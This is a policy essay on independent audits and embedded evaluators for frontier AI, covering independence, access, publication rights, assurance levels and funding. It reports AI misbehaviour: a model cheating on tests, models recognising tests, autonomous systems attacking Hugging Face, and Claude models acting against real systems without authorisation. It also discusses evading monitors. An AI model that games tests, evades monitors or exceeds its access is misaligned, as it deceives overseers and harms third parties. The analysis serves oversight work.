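There is no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for work that ends in 2028. Companies also have until the end of January to set minimum standards, so an auditor hired in December may have no finished standard to audit against. The board committee could then meet before the auditor has anything to report.

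Each company also sets its own minimum standards. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise by hiring external auditors whose assessments differ greatly in rigour. For example, one developer might pay the firm that designed its controls to spend two weeks reading documents about them, while another might give a laboratory with no other ties to the company six months to attack its safeguards.

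Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if developers had to buy them. The article discloses this. The objection is still sound, because anyone can check that the definitions are missing. Schellman's interest matters more when judging the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications, outside review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Established audit firms would meet these requirements more easily than a small research group that is good at breaking models. Desai does acknowledge that auditors and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

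Some signatories are already subject to firmer definitions of independence elsewhere, such as the EU code's rule against financial dependence. They could apply the same definitions to their auditors under the accord, but the accord doesn't require this.

### From invited tests to embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have often tested frontier models by invitation, shortly before release. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about safety claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public summary.

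OpenAI's right of approval didn't keep an unflattering finding out of the published summary. On METR's standard test software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI's right of approval affected anything else.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss important risks. Some of the worst may arise while a developer is using the model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which offers embedded evaluation, cites an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that testing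 the final version couldn't have caught, because it began much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic promised to host them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He did so after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

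Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. The practice's independence will depend partly on who owns it and what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The descriptions below draw on the evaluators' announcements and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

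| Evaluator | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
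| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a public report |

Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents this programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. That is plausible for some of the controls, but the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI may need other evaluators for those.

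The pilots are also shorter than some researchers recommend. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, calls for continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. It proposes starting with model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and those agents' security controls and permissions.

### Money, access and the right to publish

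Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

Those terms can be compared with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories lead evaluation organisations, including Transluce, that would benefit if more companies admitted evaluators.

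| | Minimum in the open letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Never dependent on the findings, with funding that survives unwelcome results | None from OpenAI |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | A handful of models, selected tests and related records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Editorial control | With the evaluator | With Transluce, subject to the limits below |
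| Redactions | Only for a limited time, to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | No special restriction | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Reporting to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

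Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluations don't yet exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

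OpenAI and its critics largely agree about what the terms are but disagree about whether they are good enough. OpenAI can fairly say that it has given outsiders more access than before without a law requiring it, but its critics also have a fair point that Altman promised more.

Their disagreement over publication is harder to settle. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, because an attacker could use a weakness that hasn't been fixed. It is harder to justify when the finding is that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

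Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't report this without OpenAI's confirmation or logs that showed it.

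Apollo Research can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as essential to the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to hide that it withheld something, but readers still won't know what it withheld.

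The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. One of the main reasons to embed evaluators is that dangerous behaviour may appear before release, and the public won't see those results. The board committee will see them, which is useful if the committee is willing to act on them.

Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. They also see a problem with both common arrangements for outside work, in which the company controls the terms. Evaluators it invites may face limits on what they report, and those it pays have a conflict of interest.

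### Does access produce evidence?

These arrangements can be used to test the claim in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports it. METR could see the model's raw reasoning, but its estimate of the model's abilities still depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating. More access might have revealed more cheating without settling how to count it.

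Evidence also requires a test that could have come out differently. Suppose OpenAI shows an evaluator a year of records in which its monitors raised no alarms. The models may have behaved well, or the monitors may have missed everything. The evaluator could find out more by staging 100 attempts to evade the monitors. Catching all 100 would be far better evidence than the records, though it wouldn't prove that the monitors never miss anything. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again.

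However, the evaluator couldn't run such a test without access to the monitors. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar argument about models that recognise tests. An evaluator who sees just a model's answers can't rule out that it is behaving well only because it has recognised the test. Access to the model's internal activity gives the evaluator something else to check, although research on reading that activity is still developing.

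Some evidence requires no special access. A customer who persuades an OpenAI chatbot to reveal someone else's address has proved a weakness, whether or not OpenAI permitted the test. Access matters most for claims about what happens inside the company or claims that a problem doesn't exist.

Brookings' claim is therefore correct, but it is a poor reason to give evaluators less access. It better supports judging the pilots by what the evaluators tested, what they found and how much of it they could publish, because the public learns very little about a company's models from the number of outsiders it admitted.

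### How much an audit should establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. Its authors include staff at METR, Transluce, Apollo and AIUC, which could all gain work if audits became more common.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
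| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is difficult because a dishonest company could leave a model off the list it gives the auditor. The auditor would need a way to find unlisted models, perhaps by accounting for all of the company's computing power.

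Transluce's pilot goes beyond a typical invited test because Transluce staff will read OpenAI's internal evaluations and records. But the pilot covers only one part of OpenAI's safety work, so it probably doesn't meet AAL-2, which requires a company-wide view. The accord doesn't specify a level. If each signatory had to state one, readers could at least tell a short review of one system from an audit of the whole company.

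Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if auditors assumed a model had no internet access, their findings would lapse the day the company connected it.

The companies' own trade body sorts outside work by its purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions:

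- In a confirmation assessment, outsiders check the developer's work. They may repeat its tests, review its methods or examine whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
- In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards.
- In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

A developer could hire someone for any of these and call the result third-party assessment. Supplementation fits the accord least well, because the forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. If the developer also directs the work, ISO/IEC would class the test as first-party. Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks closest to supplementation, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's review is mostly confirmation, while Apollo's investigation is closer to a robustness assessment.

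An outsider who repeats a test to confirm its result may find arithmetic mistakes, biased scoring, or a result that changes when the prompts change slightly. But a repeated test can miss the same attacks as the original, and a review of methods can't reveal errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. A robustness assessment would be more convincing evidence for a company's claim that its safeguards are hard to break.

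### Paying evaluators through a common fund

An evaluator that earns a quarter of its income from each of four developers could lose that quarter over one harsh report. Pooled funding would reduce this pressure. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the evaluators, so no developer could punish an evaluator by ending its contract.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle both accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by AI companies or vendors those companies select. This is overstated, since government institutes and unpaid researchers also test models, but developers control most access to unreleased models.

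Kalkar and colleagues also propose separating those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them, without relying on taxpayers. If a company disputed a finding, the fund's administrator would choose a different evaluator to review it and pay for the review from a protected reserve. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would be eligible for money from the fund.

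A fund would give its administrator great influence over which evaluators survived. If developers controlled the administrator's board, they could still indirectly favour lenient evaluators. Evaluators and developers also often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that this could produce a "monoculture", which a new payment system wouldn't fix.

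A fund also can't make a company open its files. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write down what it needs before testing begins. A body that designates evaluators would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would make a binding ruling if the company objected. If the evidence remained insufficient, the evaluator could report that as its result, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. This process would require a law or a very strong contract, and the accord provides neither. However, the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require licensed outside assessments of the largest developers every six months.

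*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains why money alone doesn't make evaluators independent. It considers them independent only if they can use their own judgement, report without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat their tests, and can sustain their work. The paper examines 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one of the joint exercises, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves.

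In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, models or funding behind it were at most partly independent. The sample is small and comes from published documents, so it may miss informal arrangements. Still, the finding applies well to embedded evaluators. Transluce can choose many of its own methods, but OpenAI owns the models, supplies the computing and can refuse further access, so Transluce couldn't repeat its tests a year later without OpenAI's agreement.

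### Who answers for harm done by a test

An outside test can also harm people not involved in it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model acted against a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

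That description may help Anthropic improve the model, but it wouldn't have helped the project's maintainer recover losses if the test had caused damage. The maintainer would have needed to know whether to claim from the institute, Anthropic or both.

The institute had the stronger duty to contain this test because it ran it. An evaluator that gives a model internet access should expect to be held responsible for what the model can reach. The developer should tell evaluators about any dangerous behaviour it already knows of, and would deserve some of the blame if it did not. A court might divide liability differently, possibly depending on the contract between the two parties.

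The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack into systems, but it doesn't specify who is responsible when an outsider runs the model. Responsibility is clearer when a developer tests its own model. Mascellino reports four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents.

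Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, as long as they follow established practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. Evaluators need some protection from developers that dislike their findings, but it shouldn't prevent a bystander from claiming compensation. An agreement signed before the test could name the person who can stop the test, the person who must warn outsiders and the organisation that will pay for any damage.

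When a test goes wrong, an outside party should also investigate. Both published accounts of the July incident come from organisations with a stake in the explanation, since the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model. The accounts may well be accurate, and publishing them was better than staying silent, but neither meets the standard of independence that evaluators ask of developers.

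The accord wouldn't apply to the vendor in the sample report, because the vendor hasn't signed it and doesn't train frontier models. If the refund agent ran on a signatory's model, the signatory's auditor would assess the signatory's controls, which would reveal little about how the agent handles refunds. A signatory could use a similar report as evidence for its internal controls, but it would still need an outsider to assess those controls, and the accord wouldn't require anyone to sign the findings.
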